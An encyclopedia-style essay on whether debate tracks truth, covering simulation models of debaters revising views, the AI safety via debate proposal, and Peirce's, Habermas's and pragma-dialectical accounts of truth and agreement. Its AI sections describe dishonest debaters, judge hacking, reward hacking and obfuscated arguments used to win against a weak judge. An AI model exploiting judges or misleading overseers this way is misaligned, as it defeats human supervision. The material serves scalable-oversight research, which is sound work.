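# Whether Argumentative Debate Tracks Truth: Formal Models and AI Debate

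## What it means for a debate to track truth

Debate is the exchange of arguments for and against a claim. It takes place in courts, parliaments and scientific journals, and philosophers have long hoped that people who argue with each other end up with better beliefs than people who do not. Some philosophers have tested that hope by simulating debates on computers. Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about advocates who address a judge, and psychologists have studied how people weigh arguments whose conclusions they already reject. Since 2018 the question has also been a practical one in artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers want to supervise very capable AI systems by having them argue against each other while a person, or a weaker system, decides who is right.

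### Two kinds of debate

Suppose two engineers disagree about whether an old road bridge can safely carry forty-tonne lorries. They read the inspection reports together, each gives reasons, and each gives way where the other's reasons are good enough. Nobody else needs to be present, and the outcome that matters is what the two engineers end up believing.

Now suppose the town council pays one of the same two engineers to argue that the bridge is safe and the other to argue that it is not, and lets a councillor with no training in engineering decide. This is a judged debate, in which two sides argue for opposing answers and a third party decides between them. Only the councillor's verdict counts, whatever the engineers privately believe. Researchers call the side arguing for the correct answer the honest debater and the other side the dishonest debater. The labels describe the answer each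 side defends, so a dishonest debater may sincerely believe their answer.

Some institutions combine the two kinds of debate. In a jury trial, the lawyers argue before the jurors, who then argue among themselves. But the two kinds work by different means, so a finding about one may well not hold for the other.

Much of the formal work on debaters who revise their own views goes back to *Debate Dynamics* (Betz, 2013), a book of computer simulations. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same framework. Each debater in its model holds a position, which is an assignment of true or false to every sentence under discussion. When an argument rules out a debater's position, the debater moves to the still-tenable position that requires changing the fewest opinions. All progress towards the truth in the model comes from these moves.

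In a judged debate, a debater who switches to a new answer after the first is rebutted loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, imagine two AI agents, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice replies that on second thoughts Hawaii would be better. They argue that Alice should lose because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. They concede that this rule would be unnatural in a human discussion where both sides learn as they go.

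A simulation in which participants drift towards the truth depends on their giving up claims that the arguments have refuted. It is therefore poor evidence about a judge who may ignore a refutation, or about advocates who never concede. A theorem that the honest advocate wins typically assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss and that the judge decides by a known rule. Neither condition holds when two colleagues discuss a bridge, so such a theorem is also poor evidence about their discussion. Their motives complicate the comparison further. Handfield and colleagues assume that debaters want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds, and so would prefer that others change theirs.

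### Better than what?

A debate tracks truth, or is truth-conducive, if it tends to make the resulting beliefs or verdicts more accurate than they would be without debate. Assessing this requires knowing the accuracy both with and without debate. For example, a councillor who reaches the right verdict on eight bridges out of ten after hearing debates might have done as well from the photographs alone.

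Researchers can find that second number in more than one way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, and set up the experiment so that about half of the judges started with a mistaken view of the general topic. They also describe an alternative from earlier research, which is to give a judge the question and the candidate answers without a debate.

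The most common comparison in AI research, however, is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge hears no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. The adviser in that study had to defend the wrong answer half of the time, and could write twice as much per turn as a debater so that judges in both conditions read a similar amount per round. Consultancy was meant as a worst case of the standard practice of training AI systems on human ratings, where a non-expert rates the work of an expert who may be misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens the judge in a consultancy to an everyday user deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The comparison is imperfect, because ordinary chatbots are not instructed to defend wrong answers half of the time.

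Whether debate appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a judge answers 60% of questions correctly without help. If the judge believes every adviser, and advisers defend the wrong answer half of the time, accuracy under consultancy falls to 50%. A debate that leaves the judge at 60% then beats consultancy by ten percentage points without improving on the judge's unaided accuracy. That advantage still matters if the realistic alternative is a lone adviser whom nobody can check.

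### Agreement, persuasion and justification

Not all theorists of argument take truth as the goal. In *The Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*, Lumer (2005) classifies theories of argument by the goal they assign to arguing. In rhetorical theories, the goal is persuasion, so an argument succeeds when the audience comes to believe its conclusion. In consensus theories, the goal is shared belief, and in epistemological theories, including Lumer's own, it is knowledge or justified belief.

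Lumer objects to consensus because a shared belief can be false, and sharing it does not make it truer. Jürgen Habermas, in some writings, used what people would agree on in free and unlimited discussion as a criterion of truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*. The simulations measure agreement and truth separately. Handfield and colleagues measure consensus as the proportion of sentences on which two debaters hold the same view, whether or not that view is correct. If the engineers discuss three sentences about the bridge and both are wrong about all three, they agree completely, but none of their opinions is true. If one is right about all three and the other about two, they disagree about one sentence, yet five of their six opinions are true. A debate that tends to bring participants into agreement is consensus-conducive, and Betz treats this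 as a separate question from whether controversy brings people closer to the truth.

Arguments can also persuade judges without making them more accurate as a group. If thirty judges out of a hundred change their minds during a debate, but fifteen move from the wrong answer to the right one and fifteen from the right answer to the wrong one, the group is no more accurate than it was. This is why Carro and colleagues count reversals in both directions.

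Justification is harder to separate from truth. In *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*, Goldman (2003) holds that a justified belief is one whose source makes it likely to be true, or at least likelier than an unjustified belief with the same sort of content. A practice that produces justified beliefs should therefore produce many true ones. But justification and truth don't always coincide in a single case. The councillor may choose the right answer only because the honest engineer wore a better suit, or may reason well from reports that happen to be wrong. Goldman adds that a speaker's justification does not pass automatically to the hearer, which matters directly for judged debate. An engineer may know why the bridge is unsafe, and the councillor may still have good reason to doubt the engineer's sincerity or competence.

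Whether justification matters beyond accuracy depends on how the debate is used. An AI system in training receives only a verdict, and a correct verdict reached for bad reasons still rewards the correct answer. A council may need to revise its decision later, so it also needs the reasons. Lumer observes that people who remember what they inferred a belief from can trace and withdraw it when a premise fails. Similarly, a council that knows why it closed the bridge can reopen it once a new inspection removes the reason. de Grefte (2022) takes the more relaxed view that argumentation is a tool with several purposes, each with its own norms. That seems right, as long as nobody treats meeting one norm as proof of meeting another.

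### Measuring success

For participants who revise their own views, the usual measure of accuracy is truthlikeness, the share of sentences on which a position agrees with the truth. An engineer who is right about the rust and the age of the steel but wrong about the lorries scores two thirds. Handfield and colleagues average these scores across debaters to measure the group's accuracy. Philosophers have disputed for decades what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another, and counting sentences is a deliberately simple answer. It gives every sentence the same weight, even if an error about the lorries would be more dangerous than the others.

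The basic measure for judged debate is judge accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer. Accuracy combines two mistakes, endorsing a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. These can have very different consequences, so *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) counts them separately. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. Michael and colleagues had their judges state a probability for each answer and scored them by the base-two logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct one, minus 0.05 for every extra round they asked for. Before that deduction, a judge who ends at 50% scores −1, and one who ends at 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15. The formula rewards judges for reporting their actual beliefs and for stopping when another round is unlikely to teach them much.

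A third measure is the advantage of the honest debater over the dishonest one. When one side must defend the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, the honest side's win rate equals judge accuracy, but it also shows whether a debater who only wants to win would do better by telling the truth. Researchers assign the sides in most experiments, but in the proposal of Irving and colleagues the debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. An honest win rate of 60% means the judge is mediocre, yet it may be enough to teach a system that honesty is the better strategy. The average can mislead, though. If the honest side wins 90% of debates about arithmetic and 40% of debates about medicine, a system that can tell the subjects apart will win more often by lying about medicine. For this reason *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a study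 of language models as judges, recommends measuring how far a method would amplify existing mistakes if developers used it for training.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) offers a stricter, mathematical standard. It defines the debate error as the distance between the winning answer and the true one. If the bridge can bear 40 tonnes and the winning answer is 36, the error is 4. A debate is truth-promoting to within a margin ε if the error never exceeds ε when both sides play optimally, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. A weaker version requires only that the average error stay within ε. Both versions describe ideal debaters, and neither involves a comparison with what the judge would have concluded without the debate.

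### The proposal to train AI systems by debate

Developers commonly train AI systems by having people rate their outputs and then making highly rated outputs more likely. Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, the system learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. Debate is one of the methods, known as scalable oversight, that let a weaker supervisor evaluate the work of a more capable AI system.

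Irving and colleagues propose a scheme in which two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and the verdict serves as the training signal, so each agent learns to do whatever makes winning more likely. The two agents can be copies of one model, which then improves by playing against itself, as game-playing programs do. To save human time, a second model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the debates. After training, users can skip the debate and take the system's opening answer. Training should have made that answer honest, since a dishonest one would have lost.

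That last step holds only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the holiday example, Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer than Alaska. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this at the start and does not need to hear every consideration for and against each destination. The debaters know the considerations and focus on those that could decide the question, until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues use an analogy with complexity theory to argue that a judge with limited abilities could in principle settle very hard questions this way.

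They also say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Kovařík and Carey contrast questions about the game of Go, where anyone can count the score at the end, with questions such as which of two immigration policies is better for society. They warn that on questions of the second kind, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer.

### Where a debate can go wrong

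A debate can be flawed from the start if its organisers reward the wrong thing. Organisers who reward agreement or changed minds may get plenty of either without any gain in accuracy.

Even when accuracy is the standard, debaters choose what to say. An advocate can mislead without saying anything false by disclosing only the facts that favour one side. Participants without a judge to persuade can also argue selectively, for instance by choosing arguments that don't change their own opinions.

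Some arguments are too large to check. An obfuscated argument contains an error, and both sides may know this, but neither can feasibly locate it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the honest debater can only guess which step is false, and so has no specific error to show the judge. Such arguments directly threaten the central assumption because they make a lie easier to tell than to refute.

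The judge may be the weak point in a debate. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether its reasoning is sound. Random mistakes matter less because they tend to cancel out over many debates. Systematic mistakes persist, and a debater can learn to exploit them, a failure known as judge hacking. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what developers would have to show before relying on the method. Because of this risk, it requires limits on the systematic error in human judgement and on the error of any model that stands in for the human judges.

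Training can make these problems worse because it searches for whatever wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe reward hacking as a process in which a system learns to exploit systematic errors in its reward signal, so that its rewards can rise while its real performance falls. After enough rounds of training, exploiting a flaw in the judge that a human debater might never notice can become the debater's main strategy. Irving and colleagues foresaw a different problem, in which both agents learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose. One agent could then return to lying and win for a while.

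## Agreement under ideal conditions as a standard of truth

Lumer's objection to consensus, that people can share a false belief, applies to the agreements people actually reach. Some philosophers hold instead that a claim is true, or a moral rule right, if people would agree on it under ideal conditions, for instance with unlimited time and with nobody shut out or intimidated. If they are correct, a good enough debate cannot miss the truth, because the truth is whatever people would agree on in such a debate. Their view would also supply a standard for debates about values, where nobody has a list of correct answers to check a verdict against.

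### Peirce and the end of inquiry

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) held that inquiry, if people conduct it properly, will reach "some definite and fixed result or approximate indefinitely toward that limit". Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, traces the idea to mathematics, where a sequence such as ½, ¾, ⅞ gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it. Engineers' estimates of the load a bridge can bear might similarly rise from 30 to 36 to 39 tonnes as their instruments improve. Legg quotes Peirce's description of the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to" by all who investigate.

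Agreement under ideal conditions comes from investigation, and talking is only part of that. For example, two engineers who disagree about a bridge can park a lorry on it and measure how far the deck bends.

Peirce himself raised the problem of facts nobody can now recover, such as the contents of the lost books of antiquity. Suppose the bridge's builders rejected some rivets on their first day and kept no record of how many. There is a correct number, but no future inquiry would settle on it. A defender can reply that investigators would have agreed on the number if they had started in time. But they would have agreed on it because it was the number of rivets the builders rejected, which suggests that the agreement depends on the fact and not the other way round.

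### Habermas and Apel on what arguing presupposes

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) looked for the ideal in ordinary speech. An engineer who says that a bridge is safe claims that her statement is true, that it is appropriate to make, and that she means it. Ueda (2020) explains in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth* that a listener may challenge any of these claims. Sincerity shows in conduct, so the listener can watch whether she drives across the bridge herself. A challenge to truth or moral rightness calls for reasons, and Habermas called the exchange of reasons that follows "discourse".

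In lectures of 1971 Habermas made the truth of a statement depend on "the potential assent of all others", and he set out this consensus theory most fully in a 1973 essay, "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth"). An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives this history. The assent has to come from an "ideal speech situation", in which everyone has an equal chance to take part and to offer interpretations and justifications. In 1983 Habermas listed some rules of discourse, borrowed from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

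- Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
- No coercion, internal or external, may prevent anyone from using these rights.

The rules are meant to ensure that only the better argument persuades people. A council meeting about the bridge would break them if it excluded lorry drivers, or if an engineer kept quiet for fear of losing a contract.

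The argument for tying truth to agreement starts from how a speaker can respond when someone doubts a claim. An engineer who says "the bridge is safe" can only give reasons, because she cannot compare the sentence directly with the bridge to show that they match. If she produces an inspection report and a doubter questions it, she must defend it with further reasons, perhaps about how the inspectors calibrated their gauges. On this view, to call her claim true is to say that the reasons for it would satisfy anyone who examined them properly. Actual listeners may be ignorant or afraid, so the theory appeals to ideal ones.

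Habermas's colleague Karl-Otto Apel gave the ideal a stronger defence. His "ideal communication community" has unlimited membership, and its members have equal rights and resolve their differences only by argument. In an essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990), Apel argues that anyone who argues seriously has already accepted this ideal. Someone who asserts, as true, that no one could in principle be expected to agree with the assertion commits what Apel calls a pragmatic self-contradiction. The content of the assertion conflicts with the act of making it, because to assert something as true is to put it forward for others to accept.

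Critics reply that every attempt to prove a first principle ends in an infinite regress, a circle or a dogma. Apel concedes that any proof of his principle would be circular, since proving is a form of arguing and arguing presupposes the principle. He takes this circularity as a sign that nobody who argues can avoid the principle. Habermas, more cautiously, uses the test of self-contradiction to identify the rules of discourse but denies that it justifies them.

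Even an unavoidable assumption can be false. A search party has to proceed as if the missing climber is alive, even though the climber may be dead. Similarly, arguers may have to expect that others could come to agree with them, but that does not show that truth consists in such agreement. They may expect agreement only because they think their claim is true and that others can discover this.

Apel's ideal usefully excludes some agreements that satisfy every party to them. Criminal gangs, for example, may negotiate a settlement that lets them all trade drugs undisturbed. Apel denies that this is a moral consensus, because the gangs have bargained for their own advantage at the expense of people who were not there. In his ideal, agreement has to include everyone whose interests are at stake and rest on reasons instead of threats and offers.

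### Where ideal agreement and truth come apart

A fair procedure removes some causes of error, such as fear and exclusion, but it cannot supply evidence that nobody has gathered. Suppose engineers discuss an iron bridge at a time when nobody understands metal fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. They follow all the rules by inviting everyone, letting everyone speak and threatening nobody. They agree that the bridge will last a century, but it collapses after ten years.

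A defender will say that conditions were not ideal because the engineers lacked relevant knowledge. Habermas did require participants to be competent in two texts of 1971, although he described the ideal speech situation purely by its procedures. But if "competent" means able to recognise the right answer, the definition relies on the notion of truth it was supposed to explain. One could more modestly define competent engineers as those whose past predictions came true, but then a prediction's coming true must consist in something other than agreement. So if the theory's conditions make no reference to truth, people can meet them and still agree on something false, and conditions strong enough to rule that out presuppose truth.

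Nobody can confirm that a real discussion met the ideal conditions. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, one can "never empirically certify" full inclusion, equality and freedom from coercion. A councillor can see that nobody invited the lorry drivers, but not that an engineer has deceived himself about an old report of his. Habermas came to treat the conditions as assumptions that participants must make, and held that they may regard an outcome as reasonable only if scrutiny uncovers no obvious exclusion, manipulation or the like. This difficulty counts against ideal agreement as a test of truth, but does not refute it as a definition, since a definition can be correct even if nobody can apply it with certainty.

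Albrecht Wellmer, another German philosopher, argued that the idealisation put knowledge out of human reach. As Ueda reports the criticism, humans cannot have knowledge that only ideal speakers could justify. Wellmer also argued that consensus theorists need a "last consensus", one that no later argument could upset, to distinguish truth from what people can justify today. Yet a "rational" consensus is only a justified one, and justified beliefs can be false. Ueda answers that the second criticism applies to Habermas's early theory but not to his later one. Habermas accepted Wellmer's case against idealised discussion.

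### Habermas separates truth from rightness

In *Truth and Justification* (1999; English translation 2003), Habermas no longer defined truth as ideal consensus. He held that a statement about the world is true because of how the world is, and that its truth "transcends justification", so even the best-supported claim that a bridge is safe may be wrong. Argument still has a practical role. Drivers who cross the bridge every day assume it is safe. If a crack appears, people exchange reasons, and once they agree, they go back to driving across or take another route.

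Ueda still reads this as a consensus theory. On that reading, a statement is true only if the participants actually agree that it is justified, their agreement brings some of their unspoken background assumptions into the open, and the agreement as a whole captures the objective world reliably. The third condition matters most, and it refers to something beyond the agreement. The first condition, taken literally, has the odd consequence that no statement about a bridge is true until somebody has discussed it.

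Habermas did not make the same change for morality, where he continued to hold that a norm is right if it would be acceptable to everyone under ideal conditions, and that no independent moral facts could make it right or wrong. Under his discourse principle (D), a norm can claim validity only if everyone concerned could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse (Habermas 1998). Under a second principle, (U), a norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if the norm were generally observed.

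Suppose the council closes the bridge to lorries and must choose another route for them. Engineers can work out how much noise each route would bring to which houses, but not who ought to put up with it. On Habermas's account, a rule for sharing such burdens is right if all the people it affects could accept it for good reasons. He treated some other questions of value differently, such as whether to preserve the old bridge because it is part of the town's identity. He called these "ethical" questions about a good life for a particular community, and he did not expect everyone everywhere to agree on the answers.

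Such cases matter because accuracy is hard even to define for them. A researcher can test whether debate improves judgement about bridges by comparing verdicts with load tests, but no such comparison is available for the choice of route, or for Kovařík and Carey's example of rival immigration policies. If Habermas is right, these choices can still be right or wrong, and the quality of the procedure directly affects which they are. Leaving out the residents of one street would remove a source of information and also their acceptance, which on his account is part of what makes the rule right. The same idea has influenced AI research, where the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for disagreeing groups to endorse, is named after him.

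### Doubts about discourse ethics

Habermas hoped to derive (U) from the rules of discourse and a weak idea of what justifying a norm involves. Almost nobody thinks the derivation works, according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jürgen Habermas*. He gradually retreated to offering (U) as a hypothesis that best explains the moral point of view. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued that the programme needs the moral premises of universal respect and "egalitarian reciprocity" from the start. If she is right, organisers who give everyone an equal say have already taken a moral position and cannot present their procedure as neutral between moral views.

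Habermas also insisted that people must actually talk to each other, not just have one person imagine the discussion. The philosopher Christopher McMahon objected that if a norm's validity depends on a joint judgement, nobody has a reason to judge it from their own perspective before the others have judged. He added that nobody could then be criticised for breaking a norm, because one person's departure from it would end the joint acceptance that made it valid. Some of the people a norm affects, such as those not yet born and patients in a coma, cannot take part, so others must imagine what they would say. If participants may do that for the absent, it is less clear why one careful person could not do it for everybody.

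A moral realist, who holds that moral claims are true or false independently of what anyone would accept, can use the rivet case against Habermas. A rule that sends all the lorries past the poorest houses could not gain the acceptance of everyone concerned, presumably because it is unfair. Its unfairness would then explain why they could not accept it, just as the number of rivets explains what investigators would have found. The realist can add that moral discussion seems as open to error as discussion of bridges. Strydom (2018), in *On Habermas's differentiation of rightness from truth*, accepts Habermas's emphasis on moral knowledge but questions whether rightness and truth have such different foundations.

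Habermas's defenders can reasonably reply by asking what makes the rule unfair, if not what it does to people who have good reason to refuse it. They can also explain how a lone dissenter may be right when a whole society is wrong. An opponent of slavery in a slave-owning society could say that the prevailing agreement was worthless because it left out the enslaved. The realist also has no moral test equivalent to parking a lorry on the bridge, and must rely on much the same arguments as everyone else.

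The realist's case is harder to answer when the victims, such as animals, could never take part in any discussion. Their suffering itself seems to be the wrong, and asking what they would say in an ideal debate adds little. William Riker and the political scientists around him rejected both positions because they regarded a common good, or the equal interest of all, as an illusion. If they are right, a debate about routes may inform people or help them compromise, but the question has no correct answer.

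### Rules for critical discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst made agreement central to their theory, pragma-dialectics, but did not define truth by it. They held that the function of argumentation is to resolve a dispute on the basis of the better argument. Ten rules govern an ideal "critical discussion". A person defending a standpoint must give adequate reasons for it when asked, or withdraw it. The defender may use only premises and forms of inference that the other side has accepted.

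In *A Pragma-Dialectical Default on the Question of Truth*, Botting (2010) explains that the Amsterdam school considers any rule binding once people agree to it, but good only if it also helps to produce a reasonable resolution. In such a resolution, each side gives what it considers its best arguments and faces critical questions. The school tests its rules by checking whether each one blocks recognised fallacies. Its members prefer a well-tested discussion that ends in disagreement to a consensus that nobody has challenged.

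Lumer and other critics replied that nothing in the rules connects agreement with truth. Botting takes up an example in which gamblers all believe the gamblers' fallacy, that a coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. They discuss the next toss, follow every rule and agree on tails. Everyone in the room accepts all the premises and inferences, so the rules provide no grounds for objecting.

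Botting concedes that this agreement is worthless, and defends the rules as a process that people repeat. The gamblers' commitments from one discussion still bind them in the next. Suppose they record a hundred tosses that each follow three heads in a row. They expect clearly more than fifty tails, but if the coin is fair, they will probably get about fifty. If they also accept that they should believe what they see, their commitments now contradict each other, and they have to give up at least one. Botting compares agreement with eyesight, which is generally reliable even though any single perception may be wrong. He concludes that people may presume an agreement of this kind to be true until they have evidence against it.

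He draws on a 1944 exchange between the philosophers Felix Kaufmann and Ernest Nagel. Nagel objected that if correctness always depends on accepted rules, then magic, judged by its own rules, is as correct as science. Kaufmann answered that magicians and scientists both make predictions and accept observation as a test, and that science does better by this test.

Botting's defence works where feedback is frequent and clear, as it is with coin tosses. It helps much less with questions that come up once or whose answers arrive decades later, and even less with the choice of a lorry route, where no observation would show that the council chose wrongly. Botting does not argue that the ten rules lead to truth better than rival sets of rules, and he thinks the restriction to shared premises is too strict. Lumer had pointed out that this restriction can force someone with well-justified beliefs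 to withdraw a correct standpoint only because the others do not share the premises. Botting would let that person introduce new premises.

The theory also assumes that participants are willing to be persuaded by reasons. They may hope to win, but in Botting's account someone who deliberately deceives is not arguing. Habermas similarly distinguished trying to reach an understanding from trying only to get one's way. A judged debate between advocates with assigned answers falls largely outside both theories, so neither gives any reason to expect that the judge will reach the truth.

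### What would count as success

Suppose the council holds one debate on whether the bridge can carry forty-tonne lorries and another on where the lorries should go if it cannot. By Peirce's standard, the first debate succeeds if it moves inquiry towards the answer that further investigation would confirm. It could do this without producing agreement, for example by persuading the council to pay for a load test. Under Habermas's 1973 theory, the first debate succeeds if it ends in an agreement that would survive ideal discussion. Under his later view, it fails if the council agrees that the bridge is safe when it is not.

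For both the early and the later Habermas, the debate about the route succeeds if it arrives at a rule that everyone concerned could accept for good reasons. The council can look for signs of this, such as whether residents of every affected street had a say, but cannot be certain. For a moral realist, the debate succeeds only if the rule is in fact fair, and general acceptance is at best evidence of that. Pragma-dialecticians apply the same standard to both debates. They consider a dispute properly resolved when one side withdraws its standpoint, or the other stops doubting it, because of arguments that have stood up to criticism. Observers can check much of this from a transcript, but how strongly such a resolution indicates truth depends on whether later experience can expose a mistake.

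## How exchanging arguments changes the positions people can hold

The gamblers in Botting's example have to give up a belief once their commitments contradict each other, but the discussion doesn't determine which one. Betz used computer simulations to study how this pressure affects people's opinions over a long series of arguments. The simulated debaters learn only that certain combinations of opinions are inconsistent, and they get no evidence from tests or experts.

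### How an argument rules out positions

A position marks every sentence as true or false, so three sentences allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 positions, and twenty allow more than a million. Before anyone has made an argument, people can hold any of these positions.

An argument has one or more premises and a conclusion. Someone who considers it valid can no longer accept all the premises and reject the conclusion, but the argument rules out no other positions. Someone who rejects a premise, for example, can still reject the conclusion. The sentences and arguments introduced so far make up a dialectical structure, and a position is coherent if none of those arguments rules it out. A debater whose position stops being coherent moves to the nearest coherent one, or picks one at random if several are equally close.

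Everyone in the model accepts every argument as valid and disagrees only about which sentences are true. *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures* (Kopecky, 2025) illustrates this with the dispute about continental drift. Opponents argued that a satisfactory explanation of how mountains form requires a physical mechanism, that drift has none, and that drift is therefore not a satisfactory explanation. Supporters argued that drift is a satisfactory explanation, that no alternative is as good, and that drift is therefore plausible. A geologist who considers both arguments valid cannot accept the premises of both, because the opponents' conclusion contradicts the supporters' first premise.

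Valid arguments never rule out the true position, meaning the one that is right about every sentence. An argument could rule it out only if its premises were all true and its conclusion false, which is impossible for a valid argument. Valid arguments with false premises don't rule it out either, because the true position rejects those premises. Every false position can be ruled out by some valid argument, so a debate that goes on long enough will leave only the true one.

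This guarantee is limited because most arguments about bridges are inductive, like the inference from ten clean inspection reports to a sound bridge, and can have true premises and a false conclusion. Such an argument fits the model only if the speaker adds a premise that makes the conclusion follow, for instance that the reports cover every part of the bridge, and this premise may be false. Handfield and colleagues count an argument as valid if it does not rule out the true position. By that definition, "Paris is in France, so the bridge is safe" is valid whenever the bridge is safe. Their baseline debaters produce only arguments that are valid in this sense, although they do not know the truth. The survival of the true position is therefore an assumption of the model, not a finding.

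### An example with three sentences

Suppose two engineers are discussing three sentences, all of them true:

- *p*: The council strengthened the girders last year.
- *q*: The girders are sound.
- *r*: The bridge can carry forty-tonne lorries.

One debater argues "*p*, so *q*", because strengthened girders are sound, and then "*q*, so *r*", because sound girders can carry the lorries. Later somebody adds "not *p*, so *q*", because the council would have left the girders unstrengthened only if inspectors had already found them sound.

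| *p* | *q* | *r* | Truthlikeness | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 1 | nothing |
| false | true | true | 2/3 | nothing |
| true | false | true | 2/3 | *p*, so *q* |
| true | true | false | 2/3 | *q*, so *r* |
| true | false | false | 1/3 | *p*, so *q* |
| false | true | false | 1/3 | *q*, so *r* |
| false | false | true | 1/3 | not *p*, so *q* |
| false | false | false | 0 | not *p*, so *q* |

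The eight positions have a mean truthlikeness of 0.5. The first two arguments reduce them to four, with truthlikeness 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The mean is still 0.5, even though both arguments are sound, in that their premises are also true. The third argument leaves two positions and raises the mean to 5/6.

An engineer who rejects all three sentences shows why the third argument makes such a difference. The first two arguments do not affect him at first, because he rejects their premises. But he accepts "not *p*", so the third argument forces him to accept *q*, and "*q*, so *r*" then forces him to accept *r*. He ends up with two true opinions instead of none, though he still accepts the false premise "not *p*" that led him to them.

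A shrinking set of options also doesn't show that a debate is heading towards the truth. Suppose that instead of "not *p*, so *q*" somebody had persuaded everyone of the invalid argument "*q*, so not *r*", perhaps on the grounds that sound girders must be the heavy originals, which use up most of the bridge's capacity. This would also have left two of the four positions, with a mean truthlikeness of 1/6. An observer who only counted the remaining positions could not tell the two debates apart, and in both, any two participants would agree on at least two of the three sentences.

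### How a good argument can make someone less accurate

The average over all remaining positions does not determine what happens to a particular debater. Consider an engineer who believes that the council strengthened the girders and that they are sound, but denies that the bridge can carry the lorries. She is right about two of the three sentences. At the start of the debate, a colleague tells her "*p* and *q*, so *r*". She can restore coherence by accepting *r*, by giving up *p* or by giving up *q*. Each option changes one opinion, so in the model she picks one at random. If she accepts *r*, all three of her opinions are true. If she gives up either premise, she has only one true opinion left. Her expected truthlikeness falls from 2/3 to 5/9, even though the argument was sound.

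In any three-sentence debate whose arguments have two premises each, the first refutation tends to help debaters who are badly mistaken and hurt those who are nearly right. A debater who was wrong about all three sentences always gains one true opinion. On average, a debater who was right about one sentence gains a third of a true opinion, and a debater who was right about two loses a third. Averaged over the seven false positions, the gain is one seventh of a true opinion.

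Most of the gain in truthlikeness comes near the end of a debate. Suppose arguments remove the seven false positions one at a time in random order. The mean truthlikeness of the remaining positions starts at 0.5 and rises, on average, to about 0.57 after four removals, 0.71 after six, and 1 after the seventh. Real topics have many more sentences, and finishing such a debate may take more arguments than people are willing to exchange. With twenty sentences, there are about a million positions at the start, and an argument with two premises removes an eighth of them. If each new argument removed an eighth of the remaining positions, reaching a single position would take more than a hundred arguments.

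Shared knowledge speeds this up considerably, so Betz also simulated debates with background knowledge, which the parties take as settled. If both engineers know that the council strengthened the girders, only four positions are open to them, and the arguments "*p*, so *q*" and "*q*, so *r*" leave only the true one. But if both wrongly take it as settled that the council did not strengthen the girders, the same two arguments leave the mean at 1/3, where it started. No series of valid arguments can bring them to the truth while they refuse to question that mistake.

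### Agreement in random debates

In the simplest simulations, Betz had the computer construct arguments at random and gave the debaters no background knowledge. Betz hypothesized that agreement at any point depends on how much the debaters agreed at the start and how tightly the arguments constrain them. Betz measured this constraint by inferential density, which equals 1 − (log₂ *k*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of sentences and *k* is the number of coherent positions left. In the bridge example, the density is 0 at the start, 1/3 when four positions remain and 2/3 when two remain. At a density of 1, only one position is left, so everyone agrees, and if all the arguments are valid, they agree on the truth.

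Agreement can fall along the way, because two engineers with identical opinions may respond differently when the same argument refutes them both. If both accept *p* and *q* but deny *r*, the argument "*p* and *q*, so *r*" will leave them with different positions two times out of three, and they will then disagree about two sentences. Betz's simulations started with about 2.5% of debaters in exact agreement by chance, and the first few arguments eliminated that agreement.

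The later course of a debate depends on how the coherent positions are arranged. In some debates, it remains possible to get from any coherent position to any other by changing a few opinions at a time. In others, they split into groups of similar positions with wide gaps between them, which Betz compares to islands. The bridge example can produce a small island. Suppose somebody adds "not *p* and not *q*, so not *r*" to "*p*, so *q*" and "*q*, so *r*". Three coherent positions remain. Two accept *q* and *r* and differ only about *p*. The third rejects all three sentences, and someone who holds it would have to change two opinions at once to join the others.

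Betz followed pairs of debaters who agreed on more than 80% of the sentences at a density of 0.4, 78 pairs in fragmented debates and 76 in compact ones. Their agreement first fell in both kinds of debate. In the fragmented debates it began to rise at a density of 0.6 and was well above 95% by 0.8, because both debaters in a pair were usually on the same island and further arguments kept shrinking that island. In the compact debates agreement rose slowly and did not catch up until about 0.9.

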